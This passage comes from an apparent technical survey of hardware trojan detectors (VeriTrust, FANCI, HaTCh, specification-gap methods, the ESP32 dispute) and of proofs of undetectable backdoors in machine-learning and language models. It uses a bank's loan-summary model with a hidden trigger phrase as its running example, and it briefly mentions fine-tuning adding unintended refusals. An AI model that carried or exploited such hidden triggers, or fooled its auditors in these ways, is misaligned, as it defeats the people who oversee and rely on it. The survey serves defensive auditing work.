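The tests never reach the last column, or someone would have noticed the wrong outputs. VeriTrust marks every untested entry as a "don't care", which means it can take any value. It then checks whether some choice of values makes an input irrelevant to the output. Here, if any other column is copied into the last one, the output depends only on d₁ and d₂, so VeriTrust reports t₁ and t₂ as possible trigger inputs. If the tests cover too few cases, it also reports some legitimate inputs, and engineers have to examine each one.

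Zhang and colleagues tested VeriTrust on 33 trojans. Most came from Trust-Hub, a public collection of benchmark circuits, and some were rewritten to evade UCI. VeriTrust found all 33, and UCI found 19. Using VeriTrust made testing take about 35% longer.

They also stated a guarantee that covers "parasite-based" trojans, which leave the normal function intact and so need at least one input of their own. It does not cover trojans that are always on, or "bug-based" trojans, which spoil part of the normal function using only normal inputs. They leave bug-based trojans to ordinary testing. They also assume that any trojan that fires during testing will be noticed.

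Waksman and colleagues built a rival tool, FANCI, which runs no tests. For each input of a piece of logic, it estimates the share of input patterns for which flipping that input changes the output. One input of a 32-input AND gate matters for only about one pattern in two billion, so the gate stands out. In a 2013 contest, research teams submitted designs with hidden backdoors, some without a specification. FANCI caught all the stealthy backdoors, including one triggered by a 66-bit code, but missed most of those that were active often. Waksman and colleagues had expected this because FANCI wasn't built to find frequently active backdoors, and they recommend combining it with ordinary testing.

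In *DeTrust* (2014), Zhang and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on VeriTrust, showed that a trojan could evade both tools and keep its payload. For triggers that build up over several clock cycles, VeriTrust's guarantee relied on how the published literature typically built them, but an attacker can build them differently. Extended versions of both tools catch the new trojans, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

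### Comparison with a trusted copy

Engineers would not need much of this if they had a golden reference, a version of the design or chip known to be clean. Equivalence checking software takes two descriptions of a design and tries to prove that they behave identically on every input. Any difference it finds is a possible sign of a trojan, whatever triggers it. Reimann and colleagues want to apply equivalence checking at every step from the abstract design to the finished device.

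A company that buys a core has nothing to compare it with. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, call this the main difficulty with bought-in cores, which may contain undocumented functions. Full equivalence proofs are also infeasible for large circuits. *DeTrust* makes both points, which explain why engineers turned to indirect signs of trojans, such as unused logic.

If a factory tampers with some of the chips it makes, engineers can compare a suspect chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted "golden" chip. This comparison can't reveal a trojan in the design itself, because the golden chip has it too. The bank's auditor has the same problem if a trojan was already in the base model. Checking a finished chip against its design is even harder, because engineers have to strip the chip down and photograph it layer by layer, which destroys it.

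Engineers can check a design against a specification instead of a golden copy. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) describes formal verification as strong when the specification is precise and complete, but weak against trojans whose behavior isn't covered by the properties engineers wrote down.

### HaTCh: an alarm for whatever the tests never saw

HaTCh (Hardware Trojan Catcher) responds most directly to Sturton and colleagues' request for a defined class of trojans. Its designers first defined the class, then proved a bound on how often the method would miss a trojan in it.

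They call the class H_D, where D stands for "deterministic". A trojan belongs to it if:

- it has a trigger, and is not always on;
- it delivers its payload through the chip's normal outputs, and not through side channels such as power use or the timing of outputs;
- the core's output depends only on its input;
- the specification predicts that output exactly.

Trojans that a factory adds during manufacture are also excluded. Four numbers then describe how well a trojan in H_D hides:

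| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | How many wires make up the signal that sets off the payload |
| t | How many clock cycles pass before the payload reaches an output |
| α | The probability that the trojan fires and the output is correct anyway |
| l | How far apart in the circuit the d wires lie |

A trojan described by Haider and colleagues illustrates the parameter α. It sits in a half adder, which adds two bits and should give a sum of 0 when they are equal. The trojan fires when the bits are equal and outputs the second bit instead. The output is wrong when both bits are 1 but right when both are 0, even though the trojan fired in both cases, so α is 0.5. This matters because a tool that clears any circuitry that has run without errors would clear this trojan half the time.

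HaTCh handles a core in two phases, which van Dijk, Haider and colleagues (2017), in *HaTCh*, set out in a series of lecture slides.

In the *learning phase*, HaTCh runs the core on test inputs and rejects it if any output differs from a simulation of what the specification requires. It also keeps a blacklist of combinations of values on up to d wires that have not yet occurred. It removes each combination when it occurs, and stops once the list has stayed unchanged for long enough. On one Trust-Hub circuit, the blacklist fell from 5,860 entries to one within 100 tests. On another, 1,215 entries remained after 200,000 tests.

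In the *tagging phase*, HaTCh adds circuitry to the core that watches for the remaining combinations and raises an alarm if one occurs in use. In the first version of the work, *HaTCh* (Haider, Jin and colleagues, 2014), this circuitry increased the area of the benchmark circuits by between 0.02% and 7.63%, or by up to 15.25% in designs with strict timing.

When a core passes learning, HaTCh outputs a modified version that should raise an alarm if a trojan of the class it covers activates. It doesn't determine whether the original core is clean. A rare but legitimate combination sets off the same alarm, so the user chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance. A lower rate requires a longer learning phase.

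### What "negligible" means

The 2014 version claimed zero false negatives for its class. Haider, Jin and colleagues later added α to the framework and made what they call "major changes". The revised paper, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (2014), claims a "negligible false negative rate" instead.

The number comes from repetition. In one learning phase, a trojan may fire, produce a correct output by luck and get its trigger struck off the blacklist, with a probability of at most α. HaTCh therefore builds k blacklists independently and watches for everything that appears on any of them. To escape, the trojan would have to be lucky all k times:

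P(miss) ≤ αᵏ ≤ 2^(−λ), with k = λ / log₂(1/α), rounded up

The user chooses λ. For λ = 40, the bound is about one in a trillion, and the half-adder trojan, with α = 0.5, needs 40 blacklists. Haider and colleagues estimate that one Trust-Hub trojan has an α of up to 0.99, which would require 2,759 blacklists.

The bound depends on four statistical assumptions:

- With probability at least one half, a further round of testing would not shorten any blacklist.
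- States of the circuit that are far enough apart in time are independent of each other.
- The distribution of states does not depend on the cycle number.
- The test inputs resemble the inputs the chip will meet in use.

The assumption about cycle numbers looks demanding for any circuit that contains a long counter.

The cost depends mostly on d. This is how many combinations HaTCh would have to track at each size in a core with 10,000 wires:

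| d | Combinations of exactly d wires and their values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 200 million |
| 3 | 1.3 trillion |
| 4 | 6.7 quadrillion |

Looking only at wires that lie close together (a small l) shortens these lists. Van Dijk and colleagues' slides estimate that HaTCh's work grows with the number of wires to the power 2d. This is polynomial as long as d stays fixed, an improvement on the extended versions of VeriTrust and FANCI, which grow exponentially. But in the slides' comparison, d rises with the size of the trojan. For a trojan with 256 inputs, their formulas give roughly 10⁷⁷ steps for extended VeriTrust and 3 × 10⁵¹ for HaTCh, or about 7 × 10²⁶ if the circuit uses larger gates, all of which are too many to run.

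In practice, an engineer has to pick a small d. All the Trust-Hub trojans in H_D have d = 1, and HaTCh caught every one it was tested on. Haider and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmarks are too easy, and designed trojans with larger d to show this. A run with d = 1 gives no guarantee about the trojans with larger d.

### Was HaTCh defeated?

*Defeating HaTCh* (Bhardwaj and Roy, 2017) describes a trojan in a core that encrypts messages. When the core has nothing to encrypt, it sends random-looking filler so that eavesdroppers can't tell when real traffic is flowing. The trojan hides the secret key in this filler. An attacker who knows the scheme can recover the key, but the output still looks random to everyone else.

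Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2018), in *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"*, replied that this trojan has no trigger, so it isn't in H_D and HaTCh's guarantee doesn't cover it. Bhardwaj and Roy (2018), in *Validating the Claim "Defeating HaTCh"*, answered that the trojan does have a trigger, since it acts only when there is no message to encrypt, and that it belongs to H_D with extremely large parameter values.

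Haider and colleagues then accepted that one could see a trigger there, but gave a different reason for excluding the trojan from H_D. The class requires a specification that predicts the output exactly, and this one allows random output. They added that the trojan's d is probably 1, because a single wire selects between encrypted messages and filler. In their view, finding a trojan outside the class doesn't defeat HaTCh, which would take an error in the proof or a trojan that breaks its statistical assumptions.

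Haider and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, though they needed two attempts to make it. Their 2016 paper treats a pseudorandom generator as deterministic, because anyone who knows its starting value can predict its output. If the specification gave that value, the altered filler would fail the comparison during learning and HaTCh would reject the core. If the specification requires only random-looking bits, there is nothing to compare the filler with, and the trojan is outside H_D. Bhardwaj and Roy quote the requirement of exact prediction in their reply but never show that their core meets it.

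But this core would still leak the customer's key. The theorem holds anyway because the specification is too loose to rule out the trojan. Hardware researchers have since studied trojans that affect only behaviour the specification leaves undefined.

### What a guarantee for a class is worth

HaTCh guarantees that, for every trojan in class C, the chance of a miss is at most ε if assumptions A hold. It guarantees nothing about trojans outside C. This is close to the bounded verdict "none of this class present", except that HaTCh guarantees an alarm rather than the absence of a trojan. How much this reassures a buyer depends on whether an attacker would stay inside C, which the proof can't show. Although Haider and colleagues stress that the class H_D is exponentially large in the number of wires, an attacker needs only one trojan outside it.

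Their classification of 70 Trust-Hub trojans suggests how easily that happens. Forty belong to H_D. Of the other 30, 19 use side channels and 11 are in small processors whose specifications don't fix the timing or order of outputs.

The bank's model would fail the same test as those processors, by a much wider margin. No specification predicts the exact wording of a loan summary, so a learning phase would have nothing to compare each output with.

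Stronger guarantees are possible for a narrower class of circuits. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) covers specialised circuits, typically encryption cores, whose result for one input does not depend on earlier or later inputs. The method takes two copies of the same design, lets each start in any state, gives both the same inputs, and tries to prove that they agree at every clock cycle. Because the starting states cover every possible history, they include one in which a long trigger sequence has armed the trojan in one copy but not the other. The copies then disagree, and the proof fails at the payload. A separate check lists any signals that the inputs cannot reach, which catches trojans driven by a timer.

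This method needs no golden reference or written specification, because every circuit in the class must, by definition, ignore its history. It covers every trigger that builds up over time, however long that takes, and any payload visible in the design. Duque Antón and colleagues found all such trojans in the Trust-Hub accelerators. The guarantee does not cover a trigger contained entirely in the current input, because it would fire in both copies at once. "Amber finch harbour" is such a trigger. It arrives in the same prompt as the loan application, so two copies of the bank's model would leave out the same missed payments.

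Other recent detectors learn to recognise a trojan's gates from labelled examples, and offer no guarantee for any class of trojan. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such detectors work on new circuits. Trust-Hub often contains several versions of one host circuit with different trojans, so a detector can be tested on almost the same circuit it was trained on. They kept two standard detectors fixed and changed only what they held back from training. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

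| Held back from training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all gates | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| One whole circuit | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Every version of one host circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

The table's bottom row shows results on an unfamiliar host circuit, which is what a company faces when it buys a new core. There, the random forest found 39% of the trojan gates and XGBoost found 55%. Scores fell on all five host circuits that Xiao and colleagues tested, but five are too few to estimate how large the drop would be on others. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports a detector that missed 31% of trojans on the same benchmarks, in a test limited to triggers without memory.

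## What if the hidden function breaks no rule in the specification?

The encryption core in the HaTCh dispute leaked its key through filler that the specification only required to look random. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, studied trojans like this, which never violate the specification because they act only where it leaves behavior undefined. Engineers normally check that a design does what it should, but Fern asks whether it also does something malicious, as the bank auditor does when checking for completeness.

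### What a specification leaves out

A modern chip has several billion transistors, and what each one should do depends on the chip's internal state and inputs. Nobody can write down the correct value of every wire in every clock cycle. Engineers specify and test the values that matter to the chip's function, and even that takes more than 70% of development resources, according to an estimate Fern cites.

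Her simplest example is a buffer, a small store that outputs data in the order they arrived. When another circuit sets the signal "read" to 1, the buffer puts the next item on its output wires. The specification usually doesn't define what the wires carry when "read" is 0, because no legitimate circuit uses them then. An attacker can therefore put a secret value on the wires whenever "read" is 0, and every item the rest of the chip requests still arrives correctly.

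This trojan is active whenever nobody is reading, which may be most of the time, so it doesn't need a rare trigger. UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI are unlikely to flag it because they look for logic that rarely does anything. Fern also demonstrated such a trojan on a full system running Linux, where it used idle cycles on the chip's internal wiring to pass the administrator's memory traffic to an ordinary user's program.

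### Which gaps can leak

Designers write some of these gaps into the source code on purpose. A "don't care" in the code lets the synthesis tool, which turns code into logic gates, choose 0 or 1, whichever makes the circuit smaller. Fern gives the example of a circuit with four settings:

| Setting | Output |
|---|---|
| 00 | The data |
| 01 | The data combined with a secret key |
| 10 | The data inverted |
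| 11 | Don't care |

An attacker can make setting 11 output the key itself. Fern compared the altered circuit with the original in a commercial equivalence checker, which found nothing wrong. This result was correct because the original allows any output for setting 11, including the key.

Most don't cares are less useful to an attacker. Fern calls a don't-care bit d dangerous if, for some sequence of inputs, changing d from 0 to 1 changes a signal the attacker can observe. Another small circuit has six don't-care bits, and only one is dangerous. Four of the others belong to counter values that never occur, and an AND gate stops the fifth from reaching the output.

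To classify the bits in a real design, Fern takes them one at a time:

1. Make two copies of the design, with d = 0 in one and d = 1 in the other.
2. Leave the other don't-care bits free, since one bit can block another.
3. Ask an equivalence checker whether any input makes the two copies differ.
4. If no input does, d is safe. If one does, find out whether the chip can ever reach the internal state that this input requires.

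Step 3 treats every internal state as possible, so it can wrongly call a safe bit dangerous but should not do the reverse.

Fern tried this on a processor for elliptic-curve cryptography with more than 300,000 gates and 538 don't-care bits. She had already found two bits by hand that would let a trojan leak the whole secret key. The automatic check took a few minutes per bit and classed 35 as definitely dangerous, including her two, 272 as possibly dangerous and 231 as safe. These leaks would appear on the outputs in the middle of a calculation, and engineers normally ignore wrong values at that stage as long as the final answer is right.

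Closing the gaps by giving the 35 bits fixed values made the module that contains them 0.04% larger, compared with 8% for fixing all of its don't cares. A supplier who had to declare every gap could therefore remove the worst ones with little increase in size and keep the rest.

### Gaps that nobody wrote down

Nobody thought to mention the buffer's gap, so it does not appear in the code as a "don't care". To find such gaps, Fern used mutation testing, in which engineers insert small errors into a design and check whether their tests detect them. If the tests miss an error that changes a signal visible to an attacker, they are probably not checking that signal when it matters.

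She applied this to a UART, a controller that sends data over a serial line, using a commercial suite of 80 tests. The tests missed 110 of the 1,183 inserted errors. She could set aside 78 of those because they changed neither the visible signals nor the record of which functions the tests had exercised, which left 32 to examine.

The three errors ranked most dangerous all affected one line of code, which decides when the controller updates its output to the rest of the chip. Fern built a trojan there that put 32 bits of her choosing on the output during every write operation and did not change read operations. The test suite missed the trojan too. She then added a rule that the output may change only after a reset or in response to a read request. With that rule, the tests caught the trojan and all three errors.

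The bank's declaration names two conditional behaviours. If it describes the model's ordinary work only as "summarises loan applications", it has the same kind of gap. A summary that leaves out missed payments still fits that description, so the trojan's payload breaks no rule. The bank would have to add a rule that summaries must include missed payments, just as Fern added a rule for the controller.

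### A test that needs no clean copy

Fern's check of don't-care bits assumes that the source code is free of trojans, which a company that buys the code from someone else can't assume. A later method in her dissertation drops that requirement. The auditor lists pairs (x, C), where x is a signal and C is a condition under which its value should not matter. For the buffer, x is the output and C is "read = 0". A solver then looks for any way to make this formula true:

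C ∧ (f[x→x₀] ⊕ f[x→x₁])

f is an output of the whole design, and f[x→x₀] is the same output with the value x₀ in place of x. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊕ is true when its two sides differ. The formula is therefore true if C holds and replacing x with x₀ changes the output.

Suppose a device should pass on a data bit x only when a signal v is 1. The clean design computes f = x AND v, and C is "v = 0". Under C, the output is 0 whatever x is, so the formula can't be true. A trojan adds another signal s and changes the design to f = x AND (v OR s). When v = 0 and s = 1, the output equals x, and the formula is true. The solver returns this combination, so the auditor also learns what the trigger is.

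*Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems* (Fern, San and Cheng, 2017) reports results for two designs, a small adder and the UART. The solver flagged none of the seven pairs in the clean versions, but in the infected versions it flagged two of the adder's four pairs and all three of the UART's. Each design took less than nine seconds, so the method is fast enough for small cores, but two clean designs are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

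The method's coverage depends on the list of pairs, and Fern and colleagues call identifying them "still far from complete". In both of their examples, a public standard for on-chip communication defines when each signal is meaningful, so an auditor can write the list without asking the vendor. For other parts of a design, the vendor knows best which signals should not matter, and a dishonest vendor could leave out the pair that would expose its trojan.

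The method doesn't require knowing the *correct* value of x, only that x should have no effect. The bank could write a clause in the same form, that no phrase in an application may change which missed payments the summary reports. This would forbid the effect of "amber finch harbour" without anyone knowing the phrase. The clause has to be narrow, because almost every word in an application may properly affect its summary. It wouldn't reduce the number of phrases an auditor would have to try.

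### States the chip should never enter

*A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz, 2021) examines gaps in a circuit's control logic. One of the test circuits, an audio encoder, has six steps, numbered 0 to 5, and stores the current step number in three bits. Three bits can hold eight values, so 6 and 7 never occur in normal use. The source code sends the circuit back to step 0 from either value. Dai and Yavuz call a move from a normally unreachable state to a reachable one a don't-care transition. An attacker with physical access to the chip might force it into state 6 by disturbing its power supply, and a trojan could use that state as its trigger.

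Their method uses symbolic execution, which runs a design with unknowns in place of actual inputs, so that one run covers many inputs at once. It has three stages:

1. Run the circuit from its normal starting state, and record every state it reaches and how it behaves there.
2. Run it for one cycle from any state at all, and pick out the don't-care transitions.
3. Continue from the states where those transitions end, and report any behaviour that did not occur in the first stage.

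The tool needs neither a clean copy of the circuit nor a specification, because it uses the circuit's own normal behaviour as the reference. It found the trojans that Dai and Yavuz had planted in two designs, with no false positives. The user has to specify how many cycles to explore and where the circuit stores its state, and a mistake in either can cause missed trojans and false alarms. The tool also can't detect leaks through side channels.

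Dai and Yavuz's most useful finding for an auditor is that synthesis tools can add don't-care transitions. The encoder's source code has two, but after synthesis with either of the two tools they used, the encoder had twelve. Across 11 test circuits, the open-source tool added transitions to two and the commercial tool to four. A vendor could therefore honestly declare every transition in the source code and still give an incomplete account of the chip. Checking the finished gates avoids this problem, but the final stage then took up to eight hours for the encoder, compared with about a minute on the source code.

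The supplier of a language model is in a similar position, because fine-tuning can add behaviour nobody intended, such as the extra refusals Kasliwal and colleagues found. A declaration therefore has to describe the model the bank receives, not only what the supplier meant to train.

### The ESP32 commands

In March 2025, security researchers and the Chinese chipmaker Espressif publicly disagreed about whether an undeclared function in its ESP32 chip was a backdoor. The ESP32 provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in millions of consumer devices. Its Bluetooth system has a controller that operates the radio and a host that sends commands to the controller. The Bluetooth standard reserves one group of these commands for manufacturers to define and doesn't require manufacturers to publish them.

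*ESP32 hidden HCI vendor commands, technical details and use cases*, by the security company Tarlogic, lists 29 undocumented commands in this group, some of which read and write the chip's memory. Tarlogic found the 29 commands by reverse engineering program files that Espressif had published.

Tarlogic said in a press release that its researchers had "detected a backdoor". Halfacree (2025), in *Espressif Denies ESP32 Backdoor, Will Remove 'Debug Commands' Anyway*, reports that their conference talk didn't make that claim. Xeno Kovah of Dark Mentor, another security firm, objected that Bluetooth chips from Broadcom, Cypress and Texas Instruments have similar commands. Kovah considers these commands a private programming interface, and argues that leaving such an interface undocumented doesn't make it a backdoor. Tarlogic then changed its description to "hidden feature", but its revised release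 still mentions functionality that "can be used as a backdoor".

Espressif (2025) replied that these were debugging commands for developers and could not be triggered by radio or over the internet. In *ESP32 Undocumented Bluetooth Commands*, Jain (2025) gave the company's technical argument that in most products the host and the controller run on the same chip, so any program that could send the commands already has full control of the memory. In a less common arrangement, a separate computer sends commands over a wire, and the chip accepts whatever it receives. An attacker who has taken over that computer, or who has the device in hand, could use the hidden commands. Tarlogic warns about this second arrangement, in which it says the commands can bypass the chip's protection against unauthorized code and expose secrets in its memory.

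MITRE (2025) listed the commands in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-27840, under the category "Hidden Functionality". The record lists their severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10, for an attacker with physical access. In the same record, a US government assessment dated 10 March 2025 lists no known exploitation. In May, Espressif's *Security Advisory Follow-Up* (2025) announced software that disables the debugging commands, along with documentation for the company's manufacturer-specific commands.

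### Documented, intended, dangerous

People who argued over whether to call the commands a "backdoor" were often answering different questions. Nobody disputed that the commands were undocumented. Espressif says it included them for debugging, which is plausible because other companies' chips have similar commands. How dangerous they are depends on who can send them, which varies by product.

The three questions can have different answers for other hidden functions too:

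| Function | Documented? | Intended? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP32 commands in March 2025 | No | Yes, for debugging | If an attacker controls the host or has the device |
| The buffer's idle output | No | No | Once someone connects a secret to it |
| CAST's mistaken refusals | No | No | Mostly a nuisance |
| The bank supplier's ownership mark | Yes | Yes | No, if the reply is only a fixed sentence |
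| The bank's trojan | No | Yes, by whoever planted it | Yes |

If a trojan is any undeclared conditional behaviour that someone planted deliberately, the ESP32 commands seem to qualify. NIST's definition also requires malice, which would exclude them if Espressif's account is right. But an auditor can't find malice by examining a chip, and the evidence about Espressif's motives came from its own statements and other manufacturers' practices. An auditor can assess documentation and danger more reliably, by comparing a function with the declaration and testing who can trigger it.

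Suppliers also leave out functions that they consider routine. If the bank's supplier has a debugging prompt that makes the model print its hidden instructions, it may not think of this as a conditional behaviour. The supplier would probably omit the prompt if asked to "declare any backdoors", but a request to list every special input, who can use it and what it does should reveal it.

The scope of a denial also matters. Espressif said its later series of chips do not have *these* commands. Halfacree pointed out that the company had not said whether those chips contain equivalent commands that nobody had found yet. Similarly, the bank's supplier could truthfully declare that "amber finch harbour" is not a trigger for the model, even if some other phrase is.

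### When the specification is corrupt

An attacker can also weaken the specification itself. Fern's overview of threats in chip design includes forcing the adoption of a weak algorithm or a vulnerable architecture before anyone has written any code. Engineers following the specification would then build the weakness into both the design and any golden reference, and equivalence checkers would confirm at every step that the design matched its specification.

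Suppose the buffer's specification said that the output carries "diagnostic data" whenever "read" is 0, and defined those data to include the key. The leak would then be a documented feature. Nobody would list the pair (output, "read = 0") for the solver, because the specification would define the output in that case. The only way to catch the leak would be to ask why a buffer should ever output a key.

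The bank's supplier could do the same by adding a third entry to its declaration, saying that if an application contains the reference "amber finch harbour", the model produces a short summary without the payment history. An auditor would find that the model does this, and could truthfully report "only the declared behaviours present". The bank would be no safer unless someone who understands lending read the entry and objected to it. So the bank needs to write its own list of unacceptable behaviours, without the supplier's help.

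An auditor with a well-founded suspicion may still be unable to prove it. Wei and Potkonjak (2013) claimed that an attacker can merge a trojan into a design so that nobody can prove it is there. A supplier accused of planting one could answer that the circuit is an ordinary part of the product and cite its own declaration as evidence.

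## What do the proofs of undetectable backdoors rule out?

Wei and Potkonjak's claim was about circuits. For machine-learning models, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely what makes a backdoor undetectable and proves that such backdoors exist. Its example is also a bank, which hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret way to turn any rejection into an approval by changing small details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, and could sell this service to applicants.

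### The definition

Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights, so the same procedure gives a different model each time. The definition therefore compares two procedures, not two individual models. The honest procedure, Train, produces a model h. The attacker's procedure, Backdoor, produces a model h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip h̃'s decision on an input by changing the input slightly.

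An auditor's test is any program A that receives a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, this difference is negligible:

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

The first probability is the share of backdoored models that the test catches, and the second is its false-positive rate. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest models would therefore catch only about 1% of backdoored ones. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n that measures the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction as n grows. Two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if the difference between the two probabilities is negligible for every efficient test.

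The definition has a black-box version, in which the test can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which it also receives every weight.

The HaTCh proof shows that one method catches nearly every trojan in a class. Goldwasser and colleagues instead call a backdoor undetectable only if it defeats every efficient test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

### Two kinds of closeness

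Some of the later results use a different measure, total variation distance, which describes how well an auditor with unlimited computing power could do. Suppose that training can produce only four models:

| Model | Honest procedure | Altered procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 26% |
| B | 25% | 26% |
| C | 25% | 24% |
| D | 25% | 24% |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is ½ × (1% + 1% + 1% + 1%) = 2%. The best possible test flags models A and B, catching 52% of altered models and wrongly flagging 50% of honest ones. No amount of computing can widen that gap of two percentage points. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model was altered, receiving model C lowers that estimate to 9.6%.

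Two procedures can also be far apart by this measure and still impossible to separate in practice. Suppose the honest procedure picks one of the 16 possible 4-bit strings, each equally likely. The altered procedure picks a random 2-bit seed and stretches it to 4 bits with a public formula, so only four strings ever occur. The total variation distance is 0.75, and the auditor can make full use of that difference by computing the four strings and flagging any output that matches one.

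With a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit string, the distance is almost 1. But the auditor would now have to compute 2¹²⁸ strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which would take about 10²⁵ years at a million a second. Cryptographers use formulas of this kind for which they know no practical shortcut. If no such shortcut exists, the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable. Nobody has proved that such formulas exist, so theorems that depend on them have to assume it, and a fast enough algorithm would show that assumption to be false.

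### When the auditor can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues proved their most general result for the black-box auditor. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box test can detect. That assumption is very mild by the standards of cryptography. The formal statement concerns models that output a class or a number, so it fits a model that scores loans better than one that writes summaries.

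The four-year estimate for finding "amber finch harbour" assumed that the auditor tries phrases one by one. A cleverer auditor might find that phrase sooner, but no choice of questions helps against this backdoor.

Even an auditor with a full description of the backdoored model, including its weights, has no efficient way to find an input on which it differs from the original. The auditor may still notice that someone has added something, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the addition in the weights. The auditor could then refuse to certify the model without learning what triggers the backdoor.

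This backdoor has two other properties that would trouble a bank. The first, which Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, is that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, so a bank that caught ten fraudulent applications could not use them to work out how to make an eleventh. The second is that the backdoor can survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method, though an auditor who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it stayed the same.

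### When the auditor can read a shallow network

The white-box theorems from 2022 cover two kinds of network with one hidden layer. In both, the hidden layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights that combine its outputs.

The first kind uses random Fourier features. Its theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same assumption. The second kind uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Its theorem assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern in noisy data when only a few of many measurements are affected.

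Under these theorems, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if the auditor has the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer used. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor could therefore check the data and the code, and even obtain a proof that the trainer ran that code on that data, without finding anything wrong.

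Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that undetectable backdoors can prevent anyone from certifying that a model is robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model misjudges them. Suppose a training method always produces models with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can backdoor that method undetectably, some models will look exactly like its robust ones even though every input to them has an adversarial example. No efficient check of the weights could then certify that a model from this method is robust.

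The Fourier-feature backdoor is less useful to its owner than this suggests. Anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The theorem still holds, since no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from the untampered one. But an attacker would have little reason to plant the backdoor, because the untampered network is just as easy to fool.

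### Networks that everyone scrambles

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks by assuming that even honest developers scramble their networks before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. The scrambling uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

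The theorem assumes that one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation both exist. Under those assumptions, an attacker can backdoor any trained network and then obfuscate it, and no efficient test, even with access to all the weights, can distinguish the result from an obfuscated network without a backdoor. Whoever holds the key can choose the network's output. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help someone without the key create new ones.

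Kalavasis and colleagues also have a version for language models. An attacker can change the last digits of a loan amount without anyone noticing, but a prompt has no equivalent. They therefore also assume that there is some way to hide a code in ordinary text. Their example is a pattern of deliberate typos. When the code is present, the model answers as a second, malicious model would. This result is the closest one here to the bank's trojan, because the trigger is text and the attacker chooses the payload. They leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

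They describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Bogdanov and colleagues call the constructions far from practical, and object that the honest models are contrived because they too must contain obfuscated circuits. This matters for an audit because the theorem does not apply if a bank insists on receiving an ordinary, unobfuscated model, although the supplier might refuse for the same secrecy reasons that motivated the obfuscation.

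### What counts as clean?

The theorems so far do not cover the image classifiers that people download from public repositories. These models are trained at length on real data, and nobody can write down the probability of each possible set of weights, so there is no standard distribution of clean models to compare a suspect model with.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, solved this by defining "clean" through behaviour. A classifier is clean if it does its task and has no planted trigger. Any other classifier that gives the same label to every input is then clean as well. They use this definition to make a set of clean models for comparison:

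1. Start with a trained classifier that came from an honest developer.
2. Add random noise to some of the weights in its last layers, but too little to change its answers. For instance, if the model gives "stop sign" a score of 5 and the runner-up a score of 3, noise that moves each score by less than 1 cannot change the label.
3. Use the noisy copies as the clean reference.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient test can separate a backdoored model from these noisy copies, assuming that sparse PCA is hard and that the original classifier is confident enough on almost all inputs. This holds even if the test uses all the weights, knowledge of the attack method and the original model. A detector that correctly passes the noisy copies must therefore pass the backdoored model nearly as often.

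The theorem covers classifiers whose last layers are fully connected, meaning each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. This includes many convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main designs for image recognition. The backdoor's key is a faint pattern that, when added to an image, makes the model output a class the attacker chooses.

They also tested the backdoor on three network designs and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%. On traffic signs, it was as low as 60.8% for one design. Three published detectors did little better than chance. On average, the share of backdoored models they flagged exceeded the share of noisy copies they wrongly flagged by 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. Each setting had only ten pairs of models, so the gap for any one setting is a rough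 estimate.

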